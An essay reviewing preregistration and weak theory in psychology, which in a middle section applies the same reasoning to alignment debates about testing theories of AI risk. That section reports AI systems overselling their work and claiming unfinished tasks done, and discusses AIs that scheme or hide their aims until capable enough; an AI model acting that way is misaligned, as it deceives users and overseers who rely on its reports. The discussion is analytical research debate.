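Meehl used the term "derivation chain" for the steps and auxiliary assumptions that lead from a theory to an observable prediction. *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) describes a hypothetical experiment with a very weak derivation chain. A researcher believes that people ground abstract ideas in bodily movements. She has half her participants jump over a gap in the floor as they enter the laboratory, and predicts that they will then score higher on a religiosity questionnaire because they have taken a leap of faith. She preregisters the prediction and a simple test, and the prediction succeeds.

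Her theory predicts this only if jumping embodies the idea of a leap of faith, if one jump keeps that idea active for several minutes, and if the active idea changes how people answer questions about religion. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the theory is true. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) quotes Meehl's conclusion that when a prediction follows only loosely from a theory, "a falsified prediction cannot constitute a strict, strong, definitive falsifier" of the theory.

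A small calculation shows how much the test loses. Suppose a claim gives an outcome a probability of 90% and its rival gives it 30%. Suppose also that the link from claim to outcome holds with probability one half, and that if it doesn't hold, the claim predicts just what the rival predicts. The probability of the outcome if the claim is true is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Dividing by the rival's 0.3 gives the likelihood ratio for a success, and dividing 0.4 by 0.7 gives the ratio for a failure.

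| | Secure link | Link holds with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| Success multiplies the claim's odds by | 3 | 2 |
| Failure multiplies them by | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Probability after a success, starting from 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Probability after a failure, starting from 50% | 12.5% | 36% |

The weak link makes a successful test somewhat weaker evidence for the claim and a failed test much weaker evidence against it. After a failure, someone who still accepts the claim should think it 87.5% likely that the link was broken, so a researcher who blames her method for a failed experiment may be reasoning correctly.

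Repeating the experiment doesn't help much if every repetition relies on the same doubtful link. A broken link would explain all the failures, so however many there are, they can't cut the claim's odds by more than half. Two successes, by contrast, multiply the odds by 5, and three multiply them by 14. Testing a theory with a weak chain can therefore raise support for it much more than it can lower it.

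Most predictions drawn from a theory depend on several assumptions. If a prediction needs five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is 59%. If each is 70% likely, it is 17%. Preregistering the prediction doesn't make any of the assumptions more likely to be true.

Meehl also wanted theories to make risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were false. Psychologists usually predict only a direction, for example that tea drinkers will recall more words than water drinkers. Meehl objected that almost any two groups differ slightly, so in a large enough sample a prediction of direction has about an even chance of coming true even if the theory is false. A correct prediction of direction can therefore favour the theory by at most 1 / 0.5, or 2 to 1. If the theory specified how many extra words tea drinkers would recall, within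 a range that a false theory would hit only one time in 20, a correct prediction could favour it by as much as 20 to 1.

### Theories that only suggest where to look

Researchers who tested theories like the one behind the jumping experiment published striking results. In one study, people who briefly held a cup of hot coffee then rated another person as "warmer". In another, people who turned rolls of kitchen paper clockwise scored higher on openness to experience. Other teams repeated both experiments and found neither effect. Oberauer and Lewandowsky call this kind of work discovery-oriented research, because the theory implies only that some such effects exist somewhere among a vast number of possible experiments. When an experiment fails, the researcher just looks elsewhere. In theory-testing research, by contrast, the theory implies that a particular effect must occur.

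To compare the two, they suppose that a theory has a 50% chance of being true and that researchers test each hypothesis with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In both cases, a hypothesis is five times as likely to be true if the theory is true as if it is false.

| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hypothesis is true if the theory is true | 10% | 100% |
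| Chance that it is true if the theory is false | 2% | 20% |
| Share of significant results that reflect a real effect | 51% | 96% |
| Probability of the theory after a significant result | 66% | 80% |
| Probability of the theory after a non-significant result | 48% | 20% |

In this calculation, about half the significant results in discovery-oriented research are false, even though nobody p-hacks or hides a failed study. Loose theories could therefore have caused many failed replications even among scrupulous researchers. A failed prediction lowers the probability of such a theory only from 50% to 48%, so researchers have almost no reason to give it up.

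The same model also supports using strict methods. If researchers lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005, and enlarge their samples to keep the same power, the share of discovery-oriented findings that are real effects rises from about half to 91%. In theory-testing research it rises only from 96% to 99%. Oberauer and Lewandowsky accept that worry about false positives is fully justified for discovery-oriented work. This counts against the claim that safeguards are wasted when theories are weak, since that is when safeguards help most.

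Oberauer and Lewandowsky reject the emphasis on timing. They compare the jumping experiment with a case in which a researcher is exploring data on memory for word pairs. He notices that when people mix up two pairs, the pairs tend to be close together in the list. Only later does he learn that a well-supported family of memory theories implies this without further assumptions. His unplanned finding supports those theories more than the preregistered jumping result supports the theory behind it. They conclude that the date of a hypothesis is a poor proxy for whether the researcher had good reason to choose it.

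The comparison shows that rigorous reasoning from theory to prediction can make up for stating a hypothesis late, but the timing may still matter when that reasoning is loose.

### What modellers need

Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend turning theories into computational models, so that anyone can derive the predictions by calculation. SIMPLE, one of the memory theories in their example, is a set of equations. It implies that people recall less accurately after a longer delay, so when an experiment yielded evidence against this, it counted against the theory. Robinaugh and colleagues (2021) agree that psychologists need formal theories, and fault Meehl for demanding rigorous theories without supplying the tools to build them.

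Preregistration suits model building poorly. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a cognitive modeller has the most reservations about using preregistration to make the research process transparent. The modeller has used one family of statistical methods to model how people reason and another to model how they learn categories, and could equally have used neural networks. Modellers often find out which assumptions matter by building the model, so a plan written beforehand would leave out most of what a reader wants to know, and an open lab notebook would be more useful.

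Reliable findings may not lead scientists to the truth either. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated a community of scientists looking for the true model among 14 candidates. At each step, one scientist proposes a model and compares it with the current consensus on fresh data, and the better model becomes the consensus. Some scientists make small changes to the consensus, some add interactions to it, some ignore it and propose any model at random, and some repeat the previous experiment. Although nobody cheats or reports selectively, the community could produce reproducible results without settling on the true model, and results that failed to reproduce weren't necessarily untrue. Innovative scientists helped the community find the true model faster. The simulation shows that preventing p-hacking wouldn't be enough to ensure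 that scientists find the truth, but it can't show how much prevention would help because it leaves p-hacking out.

### Work to do before testing a hypothesis

Scheel, Lakens and their co-authors think that many psychologists aren't ready to test hypotheses. They describe a junior researcher who fills in a preregistration form and finds herself guessing at the answers. Two of the authors sat on their department's ethics board and had seen several hundred applications that had to justify a sample size. They found that even highly motivated researchers often couldn't say how large an effect they expected, and tended to fall back on conventions such as "a medium effect".

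Scheel and colleagues want researchers to find the weakest part of the derivation chain and work on that first.

- Concepts need clear limits. Social psychologists borrowed the word "priming" from cognitive psychologists, who used it for effects lasting seconds, and applied it to effects that supposedly lasted months.
- Measures need checking with the people who will use them. A team in rural Bangladesh found that a standard task on generosity confused participants, partly because it assumed that moving from left to right along a scale is a natural way to show an amount.
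- The causal relations between concepts need spelling out, including which results would contradict them. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals' signals are reliable because they are costly. Biologists spent a decade building models before they found conditions under which the idea was coherent, and only then tested it.
- Boundary conditions state where the theory should apply. Without them, its defenders can blame a failed replication on some detail that the theory never mentioned.

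Their main example is research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. Its founders began with interviews, diaries, historical texts and observation of ceremonies, then developed a questionnaire and validated it in 19 countries, dropping any item that translators couldn't render meaningfully. They first thought that the emotion arises when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also seemed to feel it when listening alone to music, so the researchers proposed instead that the relationship only has to become salient. When Scheel and colleagues wrote, the team still had no reliable way to make a relationship more or less salient in the laboratory, so they could have preregistered a test of the new hypothesis, but not yet an informative one.

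This account partly contradicts Szollosi and his co-authors, who saw no clear reason why preregistration should make anyone think better. Researchers discovered how little their theories specified when they had to give numbers on a form or to a reviewer, although filling in the form didn't supply the missing knowledge.

### Choosing a favourable design before registering

Maziarz argues that even a plan that left the researcher no freedom wouldn't end the replication crisis. Researchers gain by publishing results that differ from earlier ones, and results depend on small choices of design and analysis. So before registering anything, they can choose the design most likely to give a novel result. He calls this "pre-hacking".

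Researchers have many designs to choose from. One count found nearly 7,000 ways of analysing a single kind of brain-imaging experiment. A comparison of 19 large social science projects found that differences in design changed results about as much as differences in analysis did, and more than differences between the populations studied. Someone who knows a field well may be able to guess which way a choice will push the result. For instance, a drug company could compare an older antihistamine that causes a dry mouth with a plain sugar pill. If it instead used a control pill that also causes a dry mouth, more patients in the control group would believe they had taken the drug and report feeling better, so the drug would seem less effective.

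Maziarz also sees a problem even when every team is honest. If 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, one of them should get a significant result by chance. If each team also varies the design to stand out from the others, the literature will contain even more conflicting results, even though every study followed its plan. Donkin and Szollosi make the related point that a researcher's favourite hypothesis influences her choice of question and design well before she registers anything.

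Maziarz has good evidence that results vary with study design. He has less evidence that researchers can predict the direction well enough to exploit it, and he offers this claim partly as a suspicion. One of his medical examples can also be read differently. Trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab enrolled patients with a particular biomarker and found large benefits, while a later trial of patients without it found no significant benefit. Choosing the patients whom a drug should help is good medicine, provided that nobody claims it helps everyone. If a theory stated its boundary conditions, readers could tell which of these designs tested it, so pre-hacking too is easiest where theories are loose.

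### How much the replies answer

Wagenmakers accepts much of the critics' case, including that preregistration doesn't make up for weak theory and that research can be excellent without preregistration. But he challenges Szollosi and colleagues to name one psychological theory that determines which comparisons to make and leaves no room for another analysis. He doesn't believe one exists. Astrophysicists have far stronger theories, and they still often use blinded analysis, which prevents analysts from seeing how their choices affect the result until they have made those choices.

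Lakens and his colleagues make the same complaint, and add that a theory able to determine every choice might no longer need testing. They also ask how anyone could develop such a theory without it first being vague. They say preregistration was never meant to improve theories.

These replies show that the third premise is false, at least as a description of psychology today. Even the memory theory that predicts confusion between neighbouring word pairs doesn't specify which participants to exclude or how to score a half-remembered word. Most psychological theories suggest a prediction without fixing the analysis, so a researcher can hope for a particular result and be free to choose an analysis that produces it.

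But the replies don't address Meehl's point about failed predictions. We can compare the two problems using the earlier figures for planned analysis (80% power and 5% false positives) and flexible analysis (95% and 61%). We again assume that the weak link holds with probability one half. If it breaks, a positive result is as likely as it would be if the theory were false.

| | Positive result multiplies the theory's odds by | Negative result multiplies them by |
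|---|---|---|
| Planned test, secure link | 16 | 0.21 |
| Planned test, weak link | 8.5 | 0.61 |
| Flexible analysis, secure link | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Flexible analysis, weak link | 1.3 | 0.56 |

Flexible analysis makes positive results nearly uninformative, and a weak link does the same to negative results. Preregistration can raise the 1.3 in the bottom row to 8.5, a large gain without any improvement to the theory. But it can't make a negative result count for much, because that depends on the link. It is fair to call weak theory the deeper problem if the aim is to get rid of false theories, but researchers who want to know which of their field's published effects are real also have to deal with flexible analysis.

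Researchers can also state before a test how likely they think the chain is to hold. In the example with probabilities of 90% and 30%, if a theorist says the link is 90% likely to hold, a failed prediction should multiply her claim's odds by 0.23. If she says 50%, the figure is 0.57, and readers know in advance that a failed prediction would be only weak evidence against the claim. If she gives no probability beforehand, she can call the link secure after a success and doubtful after a failure.

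## Should alignment theorists commit to predictions?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their theories should make predictions about today's AI systems. Some hold that a theory compatible with almost anything present systems might do must lose credibility relative to one that makes precise predictions about them. Others reply that their theory and its rivals make the same predictions about present systems and differ only about AI above some level of capability. If they are right, recording predictions about today's models, however carefully, can't help anyone choose between the theories.

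### The exchange on LessWrong

Both arguments appear in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the conceptual work on alignment. Alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, complained that theorists use words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from falsification. He didn't think it was a coincidence that many of the best-known ideas make no testable predictions until AI has begun to take off. Attempts to arrange bets had mostly failed. Paul Christiano had tried to get Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to bet. As Turner remembered it, they only managed a bet about when an AI would meet a mathematics olympiad challenge.

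Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said he would happily make concrete predictions but expected to find it hard. He thinks pressure inside both AI systems and institutions makes problems harder to spot. He said forecasting AI was a bit like forecasting the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed, because he expects AI to look great until it fails catastrophically.

Turner answered that a theory is weaker if it is compatible with anything happening before the explosion. His argument uses likelihood ratios. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A vague theory gives each of them a probability of 10%, while a sharp theory gives 55% to one outcome and 5% to each of the others. The odds move towards the sharp theory by a factor of 5.5 if the favoured outcome occurs, and away from it by a factor of 2 if any other outcome does. The sharp theory makes the kind of risky prediction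 that Meehl wanted.

Habryka accepted the rule but thought it didn't settle this case, because in the short term his theory would probably make the same predictions as Turner's, and both would earn the same credit. The evidence that separates them would come later, in a period that people may not survive. He hadn't thought it very likely that everyone would be dead by 2023, so the fact that people were still alive was only weak evidence against his theory. If people are still alive in 20 or 30 years, he will count that against it.

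Turner denied that the two theories agreed even in the short term. His views about advanced AI are based on the ones he uses in ordinary research, so new experiments change them from week to week. He also argued that popular ideas about AI risk imply claims about present systems, and that several of those claims had turned out false.

Another participant compared a theory of advanced AI to a Go player's theory of good moves. If the player also dabbles in chess and misjudges a chess move, that is no evidence against his grasp of Go. By the same reasoning, people should judge a theory about AI beyond the human level by its arguments, not by whether its proponent guessed right about earlier systems.

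Another participant, whose theory predicts nothing before take-off, admitted that this was a problem and a sore point. But if AI is dangerous partly because there will be no obvious warning, skeptics can always demand a bet that people who believe in the danger would lose, and the believers will look evasive if they refuse.

### What the older theories predicted

Turner's case depends on what earlier theorists expected of systems like GPT-4, which the participants couldn't agree on. One participant, who had joined the debates in 2019, remembered people describing the problem in terms of quite ordinary failures. He expected that if someone built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room as its owner intended without breaking a vase, many people on the forum would respond that nobody had ever considered this the hard part.

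Others cited earlier writing. A commenter on the forum had warned that a safety method might work for house-cleaning robots and fail for superintelligence. A MIRI paper on value learning had said that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. These passages show that some theorists separated understanding from obedience early on. They don't fully answer the complaint, because its supporters say that current models both understand instructions and follow them, and ask why almost nobody predicted that this would be easy up to the human level.

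This dispute can arise without anyone being dishonest, since theorists can misremember their old expectations as easily as psychologists can. A dated statement of what each theory implied for a system that could hold a conversation or write a program would have settled much of the argument.

### The case that current AIs provide nearly no data

Thane Ruthenis gave a full defence of the threshold view in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with the breadth of human ability. The argument starts from humans, who pursue goals, plot and deceive, and do all of this better the cleverer they are. They also fight viciously over small differences in values. Nothing suggests that humans are as capable as a mind can be, so a more capable system with the same traits could outplot them.

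Ruthenis thinks that language models don't plot in this way, and that their good behaviour shows only that they belong to a different class of system. On this view, using them to learn about systems that do plot is like studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win a debate on moral philosophy. Ruthenis also thinks that the properties that make language models safe stop them from being fully general. Developers who remove the limit on capability will therefore remove the safety too, perhaps through a small design change whose importance they don't notice.

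One commenter replied that AI might automate research without being able to plot in secret. A language model produces each word in a single pass through its network, and if it can't do complicated planning within one pass, it has to plan in text that people can read. The commenter put the chance that AI will be able to automate research while still limited in this way at about 15%, and another commenter thought it was much higher. The first commenter also called the post's title an overstatement. In their view, the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about catastrophic misalignment in stronger systems, but researchers could learn a good deal by deliberately building models with a particular flaw and studying them.

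Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate, and restated the main point: the processes inside current AIs don't necessarily include everything that would go on inside an AGI. This is a much weaker claim. It makes the resemblance between current models and dangerous ones a doubtful link in a derivation chain, so evidence from current models deserves a discount and not dismissal. With the same probabilities of 90% and 30% as in the earlier example of a weak link, the discount looks like this:

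| Probability that advanced AI will resemble current models in the relevant way | The observation multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 1.1 |

The phrase "nearly no data" applies only to the bottom row of the table. Turner thinks there is at least a 50% chance that transformative AI will be a natural outgrowth of language models with extra software around them. In 2026 an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience gave a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an enhanced language model. An AI developed from language models might not resemble them in the respect that matters, so these figures are closer to upper limits on the chance of that resemblance than to estimates of it. Even so, anyone who wants to ignore current models has to defend a number near the bottom of the table.

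### Which experiments would count

A similar argument took place in the comments on a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. A machine learning researcher predicted that people at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the researcher would, and offered to bet on it or to pick experiments that would clarify the difference. A representative of MIRI expected the same, because Yudkowsky would already be confident of many of the results and would say that many others wouldn't carry over to AGI. MIRI regards AGI as a peculiar kind of AI rather than a scaled-up version of existing AI.

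As a counterexample, the researcher asked whether larger models cope better or worse with inputs unlike those they trained on. Many specialists would have predicted each answer, and the researcher had wrongly expected larger models to do worse. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. In his view, an AGI will cope well with new situations almost by definition, and he fears that its abilities will carry over to them better than its good behaviour will.

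Although he dismisses most experiments, he made an exception for a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that trained a model to avoid violence. He wanted to know what the model had learned instead of nonviolence. He also thought that training a model for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, might reveal the first small signs of breakdowns he considers predictable.

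"I could have told you that" and "that wouldn't tell us anything" can both be wrong, but after an experiment nobody can tell the first from hindsight. With little effort, each party could record beforehand whether they consider the experiment predictable, irrelevant or informative. Anyone who chose "predictable" would add the predicted result, and anyone who chose "irrelevant" would agree not to cite the result later in support of their own theory.

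### Three kinds of conceptual claim

Some conceptual claims imply something about models that researchers can already test. One is that nobody can remove an AI's dangerous pursuit of goals and keep its useful abilities. Turner thinks this claim is weakened by work on steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity while it runs to change its behaviour without retraining. He says that he predicted such results in a conversation with Habryka, who expected the opposite. But they spoke in person, so others have only Turner's account of what each predicted and can't see how either prediction followed from a theory.

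An ordinary preregistration would suit a claim like this. It would name the model, the intervention, the measurement and the expected result. The theorist would add a probability for that result and another for the link between theory and result. The second probability matters because Habryka could reasonably say that a model may have goals nobody can steer, even if its tone is easy to steer.

Other claims have consequences only for later models. Developers make chatbots helpful largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours those like the highly rated ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the point at which RLHF stops working is enormously important, because if it still works a little past the human level, people could use well-behaved AIs to help align the next ones. He asked for a forecast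 that people could check in two to ten years, and said that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer.

His opponent expected RLHF to fail in systems that are opaque, highly agentic (able to pursue goals on their own) and highly aware of their own situation. GPT-4 was opaque, but not very agentic and only moderately aware. His opponent also said the failure would not look like an AI foolishly following its instructions to the letter. This partly specifies the prediction, but a reader still couldn't tell whether a given system meets the conditions. A fuller commitment would specify tests of agency and situational awareness and the scores that count as high. It would also describe the failure expected above those scores, how soon it should appear, and what the theory predicts below them, even if that is the same as what everyone else predicts.

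Possibility claims and proofs aren't forecasts. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a formal scheme in which a machine is uncertain what a person wants and learns it by watching the person act. Ryan Carey argued in a talk that this scheme doesn't give you corrigibility. If he means that the scheme doesn't guarantee it, one valid counterexample proves the claim, and examples of obedient robots wouldn't refute it. Ruthenis's appeal to humans is similar, since the existence of people proves that capable and deceptive minds with goals are possible.

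When theorists claim only that something is possible, they should commit to their definitions and assumptions and state what kind of error would refute the argument. A time stamp adds little, because readers can check the reasoning at any time. Readers do need to notice when someone treats the possibility as a forecast. One of Ruthenis's critics granted that a smart system with goals can do harm, then asked how anyone knows that future AIs will have the same internal machinery as humans. The claim that they will is a prediction, which the argument for possibility does not support.

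### When "we agree until the threshold" is a fair answer

Two theories agree about present systems when they give the same probabilities to what people will observe. Suppose researchers test each new generation of models for serious misbehaviour, and a rival theory gives a 90% probability to good behaviour each time. A theorist who expects disaster past the threshold might have said any of the following beforehand.

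| Her probability of good behaviour | Good behaviour multiplies her theory's odds by | Misbehaviour multiplies them by | Five well-behaved generations multiply them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the reply is true and she owes her critics nothing. In the bottom row, a reader who initially considered the two theories equally likely should give hers only a 5% probability after five quiet generations. The last column assumes that the generations are independent tests. In practice, companies reuse their methods and data, so five generations provide less evidence than five independent tests, but more than one.

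A theorist who has never stated a number can choose her row after seeing the results. When models behave well, she can choose the top row and say that everyone expected it. When one misbehaves, she can choose the bottom row and count it as an early sign of what she feared. Her theory can then gain support from the evidence but never lose it. This breaks the rules of probability, because if misbehaviour would make her theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, if only slightly.

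That makes it possible to test the reply even without an old record, by asking what the theorist would have said about the opposite result. Turner argued that if GPT-4 had been impossible to keep helpful, everyone would have taken this as support for the claim that human values are too fragile to specify, so its helpfulness must count somewhat against that claim. The Go player's defence passes the test because he declines credit for good predictions about present systems as well as blame for bad ones. Yudkowsky's position passes for most experiments, which he calls irrelevant whatever their results, but not for corrigibility training. If small breakdowns are predictable there, their absence in a well-designed experiment should count somewhat against his theory.

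The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same principle to changes of mind that people can predict. In his view, someone whose estimate of the risk will jump to 90% when she sees GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote, should admit a mistake. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If she sees an even chance that the next model will move her to 90%, she should already be at 45% or more. Carlsmith doesn't want people to stick to old views for the sake of consistency, and he allows that applying the rule takes judgement. But a theorist who says that nothing before the threshold is informative must also expect that nothing before it, including a frightening demonstration, will change her mind.

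She also has to say where the threshold is. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the LessWrong discussion compared his position to using physics to predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, without knowing when, or what rockets will look like in five years. The analogy is good, but physics also gave the speed that a rocket must reach, about 11 kilometres per second, long before anyone could build one. If a rocket had reached that speed in the right direction and fallen straight back to Earth, that would have been evidence against the theory. If a theory of AI doesn't specify a threshold, its defenders can say after every advance without the predicted outcome that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet.

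Ruthenis came closer than most to committing to a prediction when a commenter on the 2023 post asked what would count against its theory. In Ruthenis's answer, an AI writing software would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem, develop new mathematics to solve it, and finish with a program about as good as a human would have written. AIs would have to do this often and in most fields, while resembling current language models and keeping their safety properties. If such AIs still couldn't scheme, the theory would be in serious difficulty, because it implies that generality and danger arrive together. If they could scheme, that would support the theory.

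This commitment has two weaknesses. First, the commenter pointed out that the bar is very high, so Ruthenis would change course late. Ruthenis agreed and wasn't happy about it. Second, no one is responsible for judging whether the bar has been met. AI systems have improved greatly at mathematics and programming since 2023, and developers have changed how they train them, so defenders and critics can disagree about whether the new systems still resemble the old language models. Ruthenis could best have defined "relevantly similar" when writing it, before anyone had a stake in how to read it.

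Deception makes the test harder. Habryka expects AI to look great until the end, and an AI that was hiding its aims would keep behaving well even after it passed the threshold. Good behaviour then can't count against his theory at any level of capability. But a theory that predicts good outward behaviour usually also predicts a hidden problem. FTX's customers saw nothing wrong, but an auditor with full access to the accounts could have found the missing money. Alignment theorists could likewise commit to predictions about what researchers will find when they examine a model's internal workings, or give it a chance to misbehave when it believes nobody is watching. A theorist who expects even these methods to find nothing should say so in advance, so that readers know nothing short of catastrophe would count against her theory.

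Later statements haven't settled who was right. One critic, writing after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, argues that the classical view wrongly predicted that AI would race through the human range of intelligence in minutes and that it would always look like a ruthless optimiser. The first failure counts only against theorists who predicted that speed. The researcher with the neuroscience background has graded his own forecasts from 2023, when he expected developers to build language models into agents with added memory and planning. He now thinks he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events, but right that developers would put great effort into step-by-step reasoning. Although he graded himself, his forecasts show that a theorist concerned with future systems can make checkable predictions about the steps leading to them.

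Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measured rate. It fits badly with Turner's expectation in 2023 that models would judge their own work well and pick up good values from their training data. It also fits badly with the idea that AI will look great until a catastrophe, since users can already see the sloppiness. But Habryka had mentioned pressure that makes problems harder to spot, and an AI that makes poor work look good is an example. Each side could claim the observation as support or explain it away. To score it fairly, a reader would need to know how likely each side thought it was in 2023.

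## Did preregistration make findings more reliable?

The best test would randomly assign psychologists to work with or without registered plans, then check whose findings held up. Nobody has run that experiment, which would take many years. Researchers have instead compared published studies with and without registered plans. They mostly count positive results and measure effect sizes, because p-hacking and publication bias inflate both. If registration reduces these problems, registered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects.

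Neither figure measures reliability directly. A laboratory that tests far-fetched ideas or runs careless experiments will report few positive results. Psychologists who preregister may also have been more careful than their colleagues to begin with. Some of the comparisons mix plain preregistrations, which researchers write for themselves, with Registered Reports, whose plans a journal has reviewed and accepted, even though the two have quite different records.

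### Registered Reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports, from psychology journals up to November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* (Pick, Takola and colleagues) cites a similar count by Allen and Mehler (2019), who found 49.5% positive results in Registered Reports, against 80% to 95% in ordinary articles.

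A random sample of psychology articles may cover different subjects from the Registered Reports, and some subjects yield positive results more easily. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) addressed this by pairing each of 170 Registered Reports from psychology, health and related fields with two similar ordinary articles. The Registered Reports still supported their hypotheses less often. Their authors also shared data and materials more often and used more of the methods that indicate rigour. The two groups of authors differed little in the characteristics she recorded, such as seniority, which is some evidence against the idea that an unusual group of people writes Registered Reports.

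O'Mahony also read 12 articles of each kind for signs of HARKing. She found none in the Registered Reports and some in the ordinary articles, but 24 articles are too few to settle much, and she asks for a replication. She doesn't claim that the format caused any of the differences. In both formats, articles with more positive findings were cited more, which suggests that researchers still have an incentive to find positive results even when a journal has promised to publish negative ones.

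Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to rate Registered Reports and ordinary articles. According to Pick and colleagues, the raters judged the Registered Reports to be more rigorous and of higher quality. These ratings show that other researchers thought well of the methods, but neither the ratings nor the counts of positive results show that the findings would replicate.

### Plain preregistration

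*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, is the only comparison limited to plain preregistration. They began with 193 preregistered studies that had earned a journal's badge or a prize for preregistration, and matched each with an unregistered article from the same year that cited many of the same sources. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the unregistered ones. The average effect was a correlation of 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the unregistered ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

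A failure to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. If the unregistered rate is 68%, the preregistered rate could be anywhere from about 55% to about 79% according to the 99% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The study could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not one as large as the 52-point gap in *An Excess of Positive Results*.

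The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Their authors were also more likely to have calculated beforehand how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). The average effect in the Open Science Collaboration's replications was a correlation of about 0.2. In an experiment with two equal groups, researchers would detect a real effect of that size about 57% of the time with 116 participants and about 83% of the time with 216.

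Larger samples should also have raised the share of positive results. Less p-hacking could have offset that increase, leaving the two groups with similar shares. To check this, Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size, and they still found no difference.

Two earlier comparisons had been more encouraging. Toth and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 48% of registered studies and 66% of unregistered ones. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) drew 900 articles at random from 90 psychology journals and compared them with registered studies. The median effect size was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the registered ones. Pick and colleagues point out that both teams put Registered Reports and plain preregistrations in the same group.

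| Comparison | Registered studies in the sample | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Excess of Positive Results* | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Plain preregistrations | 69% | 68% |

The Registered Reports in the mixed samples may account for some of the benefit. If plain preregistration had no effect and Registered Reports had 44% positive results, Registered Reports would have to make up about four-fifths of Toth's registered studies to produce the whole gap, and a little over two-fifths of Schäfer and Schwarz's. Neither team disclosed which studies it had coded, so nobody can check how many were Registered Reports.

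Schäfer and Schwarz's result on effect sizes has a further weakness, because most of the preregistered studies in their sample were replications. Published effects tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment, whether or not the second team preregisters. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, the average effect fell by about half, which is close to the difference Schäfer and Schwarz found between ordinary and preregistered studies. Replication alone could therefore explain the difference they found.

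The last column of the table ranges from 66% to 96%, although all four teams were describing ordinary psychology. The teams counted differently. Scheel and her co-authors took only the first hypothesis in each article and treated partial support as support. Van den Akker and colleagues included many minor results, and almost half of the hypotheses they coded didn't appear in the article's introduction or discussion. Researchers have little reason to p-hack a result they hardly mention. Toth and colleagues counted only formally stated hypotheses, so they may have been looking where p-hacking is more common. That could explain part of the disagreement between van den Akker's and Toth's teams, whichever kind of registration is involved.

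### Heart trials and economics

Medical researchers had to register their trials years before preregistration became common in psychology. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart trials from before and after registration became compulsory in 2000. The treatment being tested showed a benefit in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) and in 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

The change is striking, but it comes from only 55 trials, and medicine changed in other ways over the same years. If ordinary care had improved, for instance, new drugs would have been less likely to outperform it. The rules for registering trials also had legal force, unlike a psychologist's plan, and researchers had to name the main outcome in advance. A heart trial typically measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, so a team that can choose its main outcome at the end has many chances to find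 a benefit.

Economists have tested preregistration in more detail. When p-hacking is common, a large set of studies contains too many results that only just reach statistical significance. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 15,992 test results from economics experiments. As Pick and colleagues summarise the findings, registering a study wasn't enough, and researchers avoided p-hacking only when they had written a specific analysis plan, particularly one that included a calculation of statistical power.

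In a blog post on the limits of preregistration, Jason Collins cites a review by Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), who found that over 90% of randomised trials in economics never enter the economists' registry and that most entries lack detail. Only half of the researchers who register do so before the intervention starts. Collins also looked up the registered trials due to end between 2014 and 2019 and found that researchers had marked only about half as completed.

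### Were the plans specific, and did researchers keep to them?

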